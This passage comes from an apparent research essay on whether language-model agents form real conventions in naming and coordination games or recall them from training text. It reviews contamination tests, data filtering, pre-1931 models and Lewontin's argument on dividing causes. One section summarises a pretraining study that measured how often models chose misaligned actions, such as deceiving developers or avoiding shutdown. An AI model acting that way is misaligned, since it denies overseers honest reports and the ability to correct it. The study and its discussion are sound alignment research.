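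If the experimenter replaces each option *x* with a new symbol π(*x*), two choices match after the change exactly when they matched before, so the payoff stays the same and *u*(π(*x*), π(*y*)) = *u*(*x*, *y*). A story about two captains who gain 100 shells for raising the same flag and lose 50 for raising different ones still describes a coordination game. A model that has read about such games could recognise it from the payoffs alone.

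New names can still change behaviour a great deal. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of four models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and removed the game's familiar features step by step. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated.

| How the prompt presented the game | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
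|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| As an unnamed task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| As an unnamed task with rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| With "Circle" and "Square" instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost constantly as long as the options had their usual names, so they were responding to the words more than to the payoffs. Llama 3 8B defected when given the name of the game. Given the same payoffs without the name, it often cooperated, although those results varied widely between runs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it defected because it recognised the game. They also found the internal tendency towards "Cooperate" in a model before post-training, which suggests that the tendency began in pretraining.

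Disguising a game therefore removes responses that depend on names. This helps little with the naming game, where the options are already arbitrary letters and the prompt never names the game.

### Changing which choice pays

A stronger test keeps the familiar setting but changes the payoffs so that an agent loses points if it repeats the published result. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* includes such a version of the ultimatum game. The responder receives 40 of the 100 points for rejecting an offer, so it should reject anything lower. People playing the ordinary game tend to reject offers below about a third.

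Only one of the 12 models set the correct threshold for the new payoffs. Qwen3-32B, which had no clear threshold in the ordinary game, rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperation always paid more, the same model always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the final round makes sense in the ordinary game because the other player can no longer retaliate, but here it only lost points. Both results look like behaviour carried over from the familiar games, though they don't show whether the model learned it from published experiments or from other accounts of how people bargain and cooperate.

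The altered naming game rewarded agents for choosing different names. Bin Tareaf reports that this did not reverse the finding that conventions form, and takes that as a sign that the finding is robust. But if agents kept agreeing when agreement lost them points, the result is better evidence of a fixed habit than of a convention that forms because it is useful.

### Games with no published counterpart

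Barrie and Törnberg also consider inventing a completely new game. They object that such a game would have to model some human behaviour worth studying, and that researchers would then have to show that language models behave like people in it. Because the game would be new, no earlier experiment could supply the human results for that comparison.

Researchers can collect those results themselves. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) started from a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other. They varied the range, the bonus and other rules to define 883,320 games, nearly all of which are certainly absent from any training text. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one. GPT-4o agents given instructions based on a theory of strategic reasoning assigned 1.54 times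 as much probability to the actions people chose as GPT-4o agents without those instructions. Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the whole set, even if a few games in it appear in the training text.

Each of these people made a decision in a single game. A new convention game would be much more expensive because each run needs a whole group. Flint Ashery and colleagues used 40 runs for each pair of letters. Matching that with 24 people per run would take 960 participants for each pair.

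All 883,320 games are also related to a published one, so a model could apply what it had learned about the original, and adding participants would not change that. Even a game unrelated to any published one would rule out only recall, not learned habits. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, predicts that in novel games a language model will depart from rational play in ways that reflect patterns in its training text.

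A failure in a new game is hard to interpret too. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Qwen2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, in 42% of the games, and Llama 3 70B did so in none. If a population of such agents failed to form a convention in an unfamiliar game, the reason might be that they played it badly, rather than that they had recalled their earlier conventions from training text.

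### Searching the training text

If a developer has published a model's training text, researchers can search it for descriptions of the experiment. The simplest search tools match words. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used one such tool, OLMoTrace, to find training passages that shared phrases with a model's answers to moral questions, and obtained about 113,000 matches for one group of tests. Such a search would find a copied abstract of a naming-game paper but could miss a blog post that explained the experiment in other words.

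Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, searched by meaning instead. They call a training document a semantic duplicate of a test question if it has equivalent content in different words, and they call the presence of such documents soft contamination. They studied Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. They took 1% of the base model's training text and all the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A separate model converted each document and test question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared these lists to find the closest pairs. Another language model then classified each pair as duplicate or not, and the researchers checked 190 of these classifications by hand.

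Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data for duplicates, but the usual filters match sequences of words. The CodeForces figure fell to 28.4% when the researchers examined only the closest match for each problem instead of the closest 100, so the amount of contamination found depends heavily on how many matches are examined.

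The researchers measured the effect of duplicates by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on versions of half the questions in a test, with worked answers, and then testing it on both halves.

| Test | Score before | After exact copies: trained half, other half | After semantic duplicates: trained half, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66% | 88%, 87% | 86–88%, 86–88% |
| MBPP (Python) | 46% | 63%, 49% | 55%, 54% |
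| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 37% | 48%, 43% | 28–39%, 28–37% |

On MuSR, reworded questions helped as much as exact copies, and they helped equally with questions the model had not practised. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied questions, while reworded ones also helped with the half the model had not practised. On logic puzzles, reworded questions helped little and sometimes lowered the score.

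The researchers then tried a lower proportion of duplicates. They fine-tuned one copy of the pretrained Olmo 3 on 10,000 clean examples and another on the same set with 500 replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR questions. The second copy scored 16.9 points higher on the duplicated questions and 11.4 points higher on the rest. Two Qwen models gained 13 to 15 points on the duplicated questions and 10 to 11 on the rest. Olmo's score on a different set of detective stories hardly changed, so Spiesberger and colleagues call the generalisation shallow. They based the proportion on the rate of duplicates they had observed for MBPP, whose simple exercises appear in many places. They had found no duplicates of MuSR, so the proportion may be too high for less common material.

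The gains on questions without duplicates matter most for the naming game. If they carry over to games, a model that had read about several coordination games might play a new one better, even if no document described it. Showing that an experiment is absent from the training text would then not rule out leakage. The result also makes it harder to distinguish recalling a published finding from having a general habit, because a model can learn something from similar texts that is broader than any one of them but narrower than a general skill. However, these tests have correct answers and involve one model at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about groups.

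An empty search is weak evidence if it covers only a sample. The chance that a random 1% of the documents includes at least one of *k* copies of a paper is

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

which is 1% for a single copy and 63% for 100 copies. A successful search has the opposite weakness, because finding a paper in the training text does not show that the model uses it when it plays. And neither search is possible for outsiders in the case that started the dispute, because Meta and Anthropic have not published the training text of the Llama and Claude models that Flint Ashery and colleagues used. Someone would have to repeat the naming game with a model like Olmo.

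### Removing documents before training

Researchers can test whether a set of documents affects behaviour by training one model with them and another without them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles in which AI systems misbehave.

The researchers used models with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of text. For the filtered model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. This removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. For two other models, they kept the unfiltered text and added about 1% of invented documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They gave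 each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in the middle column of the table but not those in the last column.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
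| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text clearly changed the models' choices, but much misaligned behaviour remained. The model trained on the filtered text still had to choose between two actions and presumably drew on what it had read about people. The study's error bars show how much the results varied across eight prompt formats, not how much they would vary if the researchers trained the same model again. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

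Tice and colleagues tested their models one at a time with single questions, but their method would also suit the naming-game dispute. Researchers could remove all discussion of coordination games from the training text, train a model on the rest, and test whether groups of its copies still agree on a name. If they did, it would show that models can reach agreement without having read about coordination games.

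An even better test might be to add invented papers to the training text reporting that naming games end in permanent disagreement. If populations then stopped agreeing, they would probably be following the training text. This would also take less compute than training from scratch, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their well-behaved examples by adding them only in the last tenth of base training.

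Post-training would complicate both designs. After identical post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, although before post-training it had made more in situations those stories covered. Researchers would therefore have to test the groups both before and after post-training.

Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. *DETER* (2026) reports that its classifier for removing medical text would leave in 15% of medical documents at the threshold that best balanced two kinds of error. Even a few such documents let a model improve quickly on the subject. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing documents relevant to a fact made models less likely to learn it but did not always prevent it.

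Filtering can still have a large effect when the subject has clear boundaries. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, filtering slowed progress on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

Coordination has no such boundaries, so a filter could remove every paper on game theory and still leave countless stories in which people settle on a meeting place, take up a friend's nickname for someone or repeat what worked last time. Removing those as well would take out much of fiction and most recorded conversation. A model trained on what remained might not understand an instruction to match its partner. If populations of that model then failed to agree, researchers couldn't tell whether the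 models lacked a tendency to coordinate or the ability to follow the prompt.

### Training only on old text

Training only on text from before a cut-off date removes the whole literature on a more recent subject, without anyone having to decide which documents are about it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens with a cut-off of 1913.

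A model trained only on text from before 1931 could not recall the naming-game literature, which is far more recent, but its training text could still include descriptions of conventions. In a volume published in 1740, the philosopher David Hume described two men who row a boat by convention, without having promised each other anything. Novels, letters and newspapers from before 1931 are also full of people adopting each other's words. If groups of talkie agents formed conventions, that would be strong evidence that they were not recalling the naming-game literature, but very little evidence that they had not learned the habit of adopting each other's words from human text.

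No published experiment appears to have tested such groups. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) instead had 240 people talk briefly with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predict its moral judgements. Those who used talkie became less inclined to think that people were more moral in the past.

A group experiment with talkie would have to account for modern influence from both its training text and its post-training. Levine and colleagues describe models of this kind as "contamination-free by construction", but they also report that talkie knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because later text got past their filter. For post-training, they began with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained it on conversations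 with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in lists, like a modern website. Post-training with current models could also introduce a habit of agreeing with a partner.

Experimenters could avoid the influence of post-training by using the pretrained version of talkie and reading its probabilities for each possible memory, as Flint and colleagues did with current models. They could also compare talkie with the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues trained on recent web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation. This would come close to varying only the pretraining text, an experiment that Itzhak and colleagues rejected as too costly.

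But the text differs in more than its date. Software transcribed the old pages from scans and made many errors. In controlled tests, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, or 70% after simple cleaning. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a date-limited one only in its cut-off. They also kept the free conversation in their experiment short, partly because talkie loses coherence over long exchanges more than current models do. That weakness could matter in a game with a growing history. If the twin's groups agreed and talkie's did not, poor data could be the reason.

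### Agents with no human text

Experiments can leave out human text entirely only if they use agents that are not language models. The agents in the classical naming game are a few lines of code, and in Bin Tareaf's simulations they also reached agreement, but more slowly than the language models.

The agents will always agree eventually. Any agent with a name on its list could happen to say that name twice to each of the others. A hearer without the name adds it the first time, and the second time the names match and both agents delete all others. After at most 2(*N* − 1) such exchanges, all *N* agents have only that name, and nothing can change. This sequence is unlikely, but its probability never falls below some fixed positive number, so if play continues long enough, the population will reach agreement through this sequence or another.

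Neural networks that learn only by playing can also form conventions, as shown in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, described at the start. Their dependence on frequent weight updates is good evidence that the networks formed these conventions by learning from exchanges.

So agents can form a convention by interacting, without any human text, as long as they have some rule for keeping what works. A programmer writes that rule in the classical game, whereas a population of language models acquires it in training.

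However, the classical rule treats all names alike, as the discussion of pruned word lists showed, so interaction under that rule cannot explain a collective bias.

A resemblance to human behaviour also does not show that agents learned the behaviour from human text. Bin Tareaf simulated a simple learner that repeats actions that have brought rewards. It cooperated in 42% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, within the 20% to 50% range reported for people, while none of the 12 language models fell within that range. The learner matched people less well in a public-goods game, where people's contributions decline but its own hardly did.

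Simulations of rule-based agents, which have no human text to learn from, show that interaction can produce a convention, but not that it did so in a population of language models. Language models might agree because they build up a convention from local exchanges, as the rule-based agents do, or because every model already expects the same name to win. The rule-based simulation would give the same result in either case.

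## Why the two causes may not divide into shares

When the effect of one cause depends on the other, a convention can't be divided into shares, such as 60% from training and 40% from interaction. This would hold even if researchers had chosen every word of a model's training text and recorded every exchange in a group.

### Bricks and mortar

The argument comes from genetics, where Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, was responding to attempts to divide human traits such as IQ between genes and environment. If two people lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. A convention among language models is like the second wall, because it forms only if the agents have both exchanges with partners and a policy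 for responding to them.

Lewontin distinguishes this problem from choosing between alternative causes, such as whether a patient's condition comes from one rare gene or from many common ones acting together with the environment. The question of whether a model recalled a paper on naming games or followed a general habit is closer to a choice between alternatives, and an experiment could in principle answer it. Training and interaction are not alternatives in this sense, because every group of language models needs both.

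Researchers often try to avoid the problem by dividing up the variation between cases instead. Analysis of variance, the usual method, measures how much of the variation in a set of results goes with each factor. The trouble shows up in an invented example with two models that choose between X and Y:

| | Chooses X alone | Chooses X in a group | Effect of grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 90% | +40 points |
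| Model 2 | 50% | 10% | −40 points |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Grouping moves each model by 40 points, but some move up and others down, so the average effect is zero. The real models that chose between "her" and "his" diverged in much the same way in groups.

Dividing up a single difference doesn't work either. Suppose model 1 in a group chooses X 40 points more often than model 2 does alone. If we start with model 2 alone and swap in model 1 before forming the group, the swap adds nothing and grouping adds 40 points. If we form the group first, grouping subtracts 40 points and the swap adds 80. Both calculations are correct, so even whether grouping raises or lowers the figure depends on the order of the steps.

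The shares of variance also depend on which cases the researcher includes. The next table shows the results of an analysis of variance on the same two models in different mixes. The last column gives the share that comes from particular combinations of model and setting, and so belongs to neither factor separately.

| Cases in the sample | Share for model | Share for grouping | Share for the combination |
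|---|---|---|---|
| Both models equally, half the tests in groups | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Both models equally, 80% of the tests in groups | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Three-quarters model 1, half the tests in groups | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Only model 1, half the tests in groups | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Neither model's behaviour changes from row to row. Researchers could try to agree on a standard mix, but *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's argument, lists several candidates, including a uniform mix, one chosen to suit the researcher's interests and one that reflects history. For language models, it is also unclear whether every model should count equally or in proportion to its use.

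Lewontin allows one exception, for causes whose effects add. For example, if grouping added ten points to every model's figure, its effect would be the same in any sample. The regression equations described earlier assume that effects add in this way, at least within each model. Testing that assumption requires a wide range of cases, because a narrow sample can easily make two causes look independent when they are not.

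Despite this argument, many causal questions have definite answers, because each specifies a starting point, a change and what stays fixed. For example, if we take model 1 out of its group, it chooses X 50% of the time instead of 90%. If we replace every copy of model 1 in a group with model 2, the rate falls from 90% to 10%.

Lewontin recommends studying the whole table of such answers, which geneticists call a norm of reaction. It shows the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. Nobody can make this table for complex human traits, because the same person cannot grow up in many environments. Language models are easier to study this way, since an experimenter can put identical copies into as many groups as the budget allows. For small games, researchers can even compute the group outcomes from stored policies.

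### A chain that ends at the learners' own bias

In some cases, interaction does little more than bring out what the participants already believed. The clearest example is a theorem in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) about a chain of people who learn a language from each other. Each learner hears some speech, works out which language probably produced it, and speaks that language to the next learner.

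Each learner starts with a prior, *P*(*h*), which is the probability it gives to each language *h* before hearing anything. After hearing data *d*, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}, \qquad P(d) = \sum_{h} P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

It then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities. Suppose that at some point in the chain, the probability that a learner speaks each language equals the prior. The next learner then hears data *d* with probability *P*(*d*), and the probability that it picks language *h* is:

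$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}\,P(d) = P(h)\sum_d P(d \mid h) = P(h)$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of everything a speaker of *h* might say add up to 1. So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. If the chain can also get from any language to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle, it will approach the prior wherever it starts.

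Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and learners give A a prior probability of 60%. Each learner hears one word, which points to the speaker's language 80% of the time.

| Learners since the start | Chance of A if the first speaker used A | Chance of A if the first speaker used B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 74% | 39% |
| 2 | 65% | 53% |
| 3 | 62% | 57% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% |

The first speaker's influence fades because it reaches later learners only indirectly, while the prior acts again at every step. Someone who saw only the ends of many such chains would discover the learners' bias but nothing about how the chains began. No process in this literature comes closer to producing an outcome due entirely to what the participants brought with them, but it still requires a series of exchanges.

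Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another, including limits on memory and the learning method itself. A language model's prior in this sense would combine the effects of pretraining, post-training, the network's design and probably the wording of the prompt, so it is not the same as the training text.

The theorem also assumes that all learners have the same prior, that they know how speakers of each language produce their words, and that each learns from one predecessor. The most fragile assumption is that they choose a language at random, in proportion to their updated probabilities. If the learners in the example always chose the most likely language instead, they would choose whichever language the word they heard favored, and A would end up with 50%. With a prior of 85% for A, they would choose A whatever they heard, and A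 would end up with 100%. Griffiths and Kalish show that in other cases, always choosing the most likely language can give a slight preference the same effect as a strong one.

Naming-game agents break several of these assumptions. They remember several partners, and the game rewards them for matching. By contrast, in the version of the theorem for very large populations, each learner hears from one random member, and the share of people speaking A approaches 60% and stays there, so the population never agrees. Most naming-game populations do reach agreement, so a prior alone cannot explain their behavior.

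### Passing guesses and messages between models

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used such chains to measure GPT-4's prior beliefs. In one task, they told the model how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. A program treated the answer as the coin's bias, simulated ten new flips and put the result in the next prompt. After 12 steps, most of the 100 chains had ended close to all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths took this to be GPT-4's prior and noted that chains run with people had ended similarly.

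Cui and Yu (2025) found in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model with no beliefs about coins could give the same result. Suppose the model always repeats the proportion it has just seen, so that three heads in ten become a prediction of 30 in 100. The next ten flips may by chance include two heads or four, and the model then repeats that proportion. Eventually a set of flips comes up all heads or all tails, and the prediction stops changing. The average number of heads across chains stays the same, so chains that start at three heads in ten end at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70% of the time.

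Here a researcher would attribute the pattern to something the model had learned, when the experimenter's procedure and chance had produced it. Sceptics usually worry about the opposite mistake.

Cui and Yu propose starting the chains from different points. A chain that reveals the model's prior should end in the same place wherever it starts, but if the model only repeats its input, the result should depend on the start. GPT-4o-mini's results did depend on the start, and closely followed the prediction for a model that repeats proportions. Llama 3.1 70B and two Claude models each gave the same result from every start, but those results were not at the extremes. The Claude chains centred on an even split and the Llama chains leaned towards few heads. When the task was to predict a man's lifespan from his current age, all six models gave similar results from every start.

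Passing this test does not prove that the end point is a prior. GPT-4o's coin chains nearly always ended at all heads, wherever they started, and Cui and Yu attribute this to the model's tendency not to predict zero heads. That left all heads as the only extreme where a chain could get stuck. They did not test GPT-4 itself, so its coin result could still reflect a prior.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed whole messages along chains of 100 Gemini 3.0 Flash agents, each of which had to share the important parts with the next. The ten starting texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners, in wording that ranged from very hesitant to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the gap between the most and least assertive texts shrank from 4.81 to 0.60 points, as the texts converged from both directions on a score of around 4.4.

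This looks much like convergence to a prior, and the movement from both directions rules out a simple tendency to sound more certain with each retelling. But the agents were summarising rather than inferring a hypothesis, and the instruction to share what is important may have helped to set the end point. Changing the instruction could test this. The starting texts also still made a difference, with those that began as assertive ending at 4.54 on average and the hesitant ones at 4.29. Under the theorem, this difference should eventually vanish. It may need more than 100 steps to do so, or some messages may have reached a form that later agents copied almost unchanged.

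The weights stayed fixed in all these chains. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the same theory to models retrained on their own output, where each generation's bias can pass into the next one's weights. Even the distinction between what a model learned in training and what it picked up from other models then becomes less clear.

### The person and the situation

Psychologists have long argued over whether people's behaviour depends mainly on stable traits or on the situations they are in. Interactionists hold that the effect of each depends on the other. Ferrarotti and colleagues want to study groups of language models in the same way. The trained model corresponds to the person, and the prompt, partners and history of exchanges correspond to the situation.

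They accept that the weights stay fixed but argue that the group produces something new, which they call "second-order emergence". They answer the objection that models trained alike will all behave alike by arguing that identical agents can produce different collective outcomes, depending on how the agents start and who meets whom.

The best evidence for this view is that the same policies can lead to opposite conventions, as GPT-4o's did with "she" and "he" when only the pattern of contacts changed. Someone who knew everything about GPT-4o's training, but not who would meet whom, could not have predicted which convention would form. Similarly, every driver in a traffic jam learned to brake before joining the road, but their driving lessons don't explain where the jam formed. A learned disposition can be one part of an emergent process, so tracing the disposition to human text does not show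 that the process was an illusion.

Interactionism risks being compatible with any result. Its proponents can attribute a difference between two models to the person, and a difference in one model's behavior between two groups to the situation. The theory becomes informative when it predicts which situations will change which models. Ferrarotti and colleagues also call for benchmarks that isolate the contributions of person and situation, which is hard to reconcile with their own theory. Benchmarks that vary one while holding the other fixed will be useful, but Lewontin's objection applies to any that are meant to assign a percentage to each.

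*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had groups of agents act out 30 classic social experiments, then checked whether changing one condition had an effect in the same direction as in the original studies of people. A model's score is the share of effects in the right direction minus the share in the wrong one. Eight models scored between 0.14 and 0.45. Rewording the instruction that gave agents their roles changed the score of one model, GLM-5.3, from as low as 0.22 to as high as 0.59. The wording seems to matter slightly more than the model, but testing a wider range of models or a narrower range of wordings could easily reverse that ranking.

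### When origin decides what a simulation is worth

The sceptic can accept all of this and still have a strong case, because the case is about what a simulation can tell us about people. Suppose a researcher thinks a published finding has a 70% chance of being true, and a simulation then reproduces it. If the simulation would reproduce the finding 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the estimate stays at 70%. If it would do so 80% of the time when the finding was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the estimate rises to 86%. The two simulations might produce identical transcripts, but they differ in whether the agents' dispositions depend on how people behave or only on what researchers have published.

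Showing that the agents really influenced each other does not answer this objection. If they learned how to respond from reports of a mistaken experiment, the result would reproduce the mistake even though the exchange between them was real. The mechanism matters most for predicting or changing how a group of agents behaves, while the origin of the behavior matters most for using the group as evidence about something else.

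Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence against the simplest form of the sceptic's worry, that a model will reproduce a result it knows. When given descriptions of the experiments, GLM-5.3 predicted the direction of the effect correctly 92% of the time. Groups of GLM-5.3 agents produced an effect in the right direction only 66% of the time, and in the wrong direction 21%. Giving the agents the model's own prediction raised the score only from 0.45 to 0.52, which could be due to chance. All eight models were better at predicting effects than at reproducing them.

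Knowing a result is therefore often not enough to reproduce it. But this does not rule out recall in the simulations that succeeded. Such knowledge may influence a naming game more easily than most of these experiments, because an agent that expects agreement also earns points for agreeing.

The same work supports a second sceptical argument, which does not depend on leakage. Agents can match people's individual choices and still fail to reproduce how groups behave. Zheng and colleagues prove this with an example in which two players each pick 0 or 1 at random. In the second round, the first player repeats its choice. The second player also repeats its own, unless it has seen the first player's choice. If it has, a person copies that choice and a model picks the opposite. Whether the players are people or models, each picks 1 half the time in every round, so counting individual choices would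 reveal no difference. But showing the second player the first player's choice raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 100% among people and lowers it from 50% to zero among models.

A simulation can therefore be inaccurate even if its agents learned their habits from human text, and comparing its results directly with people's behavior is better evidence of accuracy than knowing where the habits came from. If researchers had human results for the exact case they cared about, the origin of the habits would hardly matter, but they wouldn't need the simulation either. Origin matters when they want to simulate cases they can't check, such as a rule nobody has tried or a group too large to recruit.

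### People who have read the research

People learn from social science too, as Barrie and Törnberg point out at the end of their critique. They cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who considers this a basic condition of social science and calls it the double hermeneutic (Giddens 1984). Researchers build their concepts on the ones people already use to make sense of their lives, and people may then adopt the researchers' concepts and act on them. For example, an investor may well behave differently after reading an economist.

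Their other example, the economics students, is less secure. *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?* (Carter and Irons, 1991) tested the students with an ultimatum game, according to *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993). That game involves dividing money, not agreeing on a convention as in a coordination game. A literature review by Stand-Up Economist reports that economics students offered less and were willing to accept less, which is closer to what theory predicts for purely self-interested players.

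Carter and Irons concluded that economists are "born, not made" (quoted in Frey and Meier, 2003), meaning that people who already behave this way choose to study economics, not that they learn the behaviour from it. Other researchers disagree, and Frey and Meier describe the literature as far from uniform. A difference in behaviour between two groups with different training does not by itself show that the training caused it, and the same is true of two language models.

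The general comparison holds without this example, because some people have certainly read about the games researchers ask them to play. The comparison weakens the claim that prior knowledge makes a convention unreal. If a room of game theorists settled on a shared word, the word would still be their convention, and their expertise would help explain how they reached it. Likewise, a group of language models could form a real convention while drawing on papers about conventions.

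It does much less to weaken the objection to using models as stand-ins for people. When people act on a theory they have read, a study that records their behaviour is still accurate about people. A model that acts on the same theory may show only what the theory predicts. Researchers who suspect that knowledge of economics is affecting their results can also compare people who have studied it with people who haven't. The naming-game experiments had no such comparison group, because nobody could supply a copy of Llama or Claude trained on the same human text with only the research on conventions removed.
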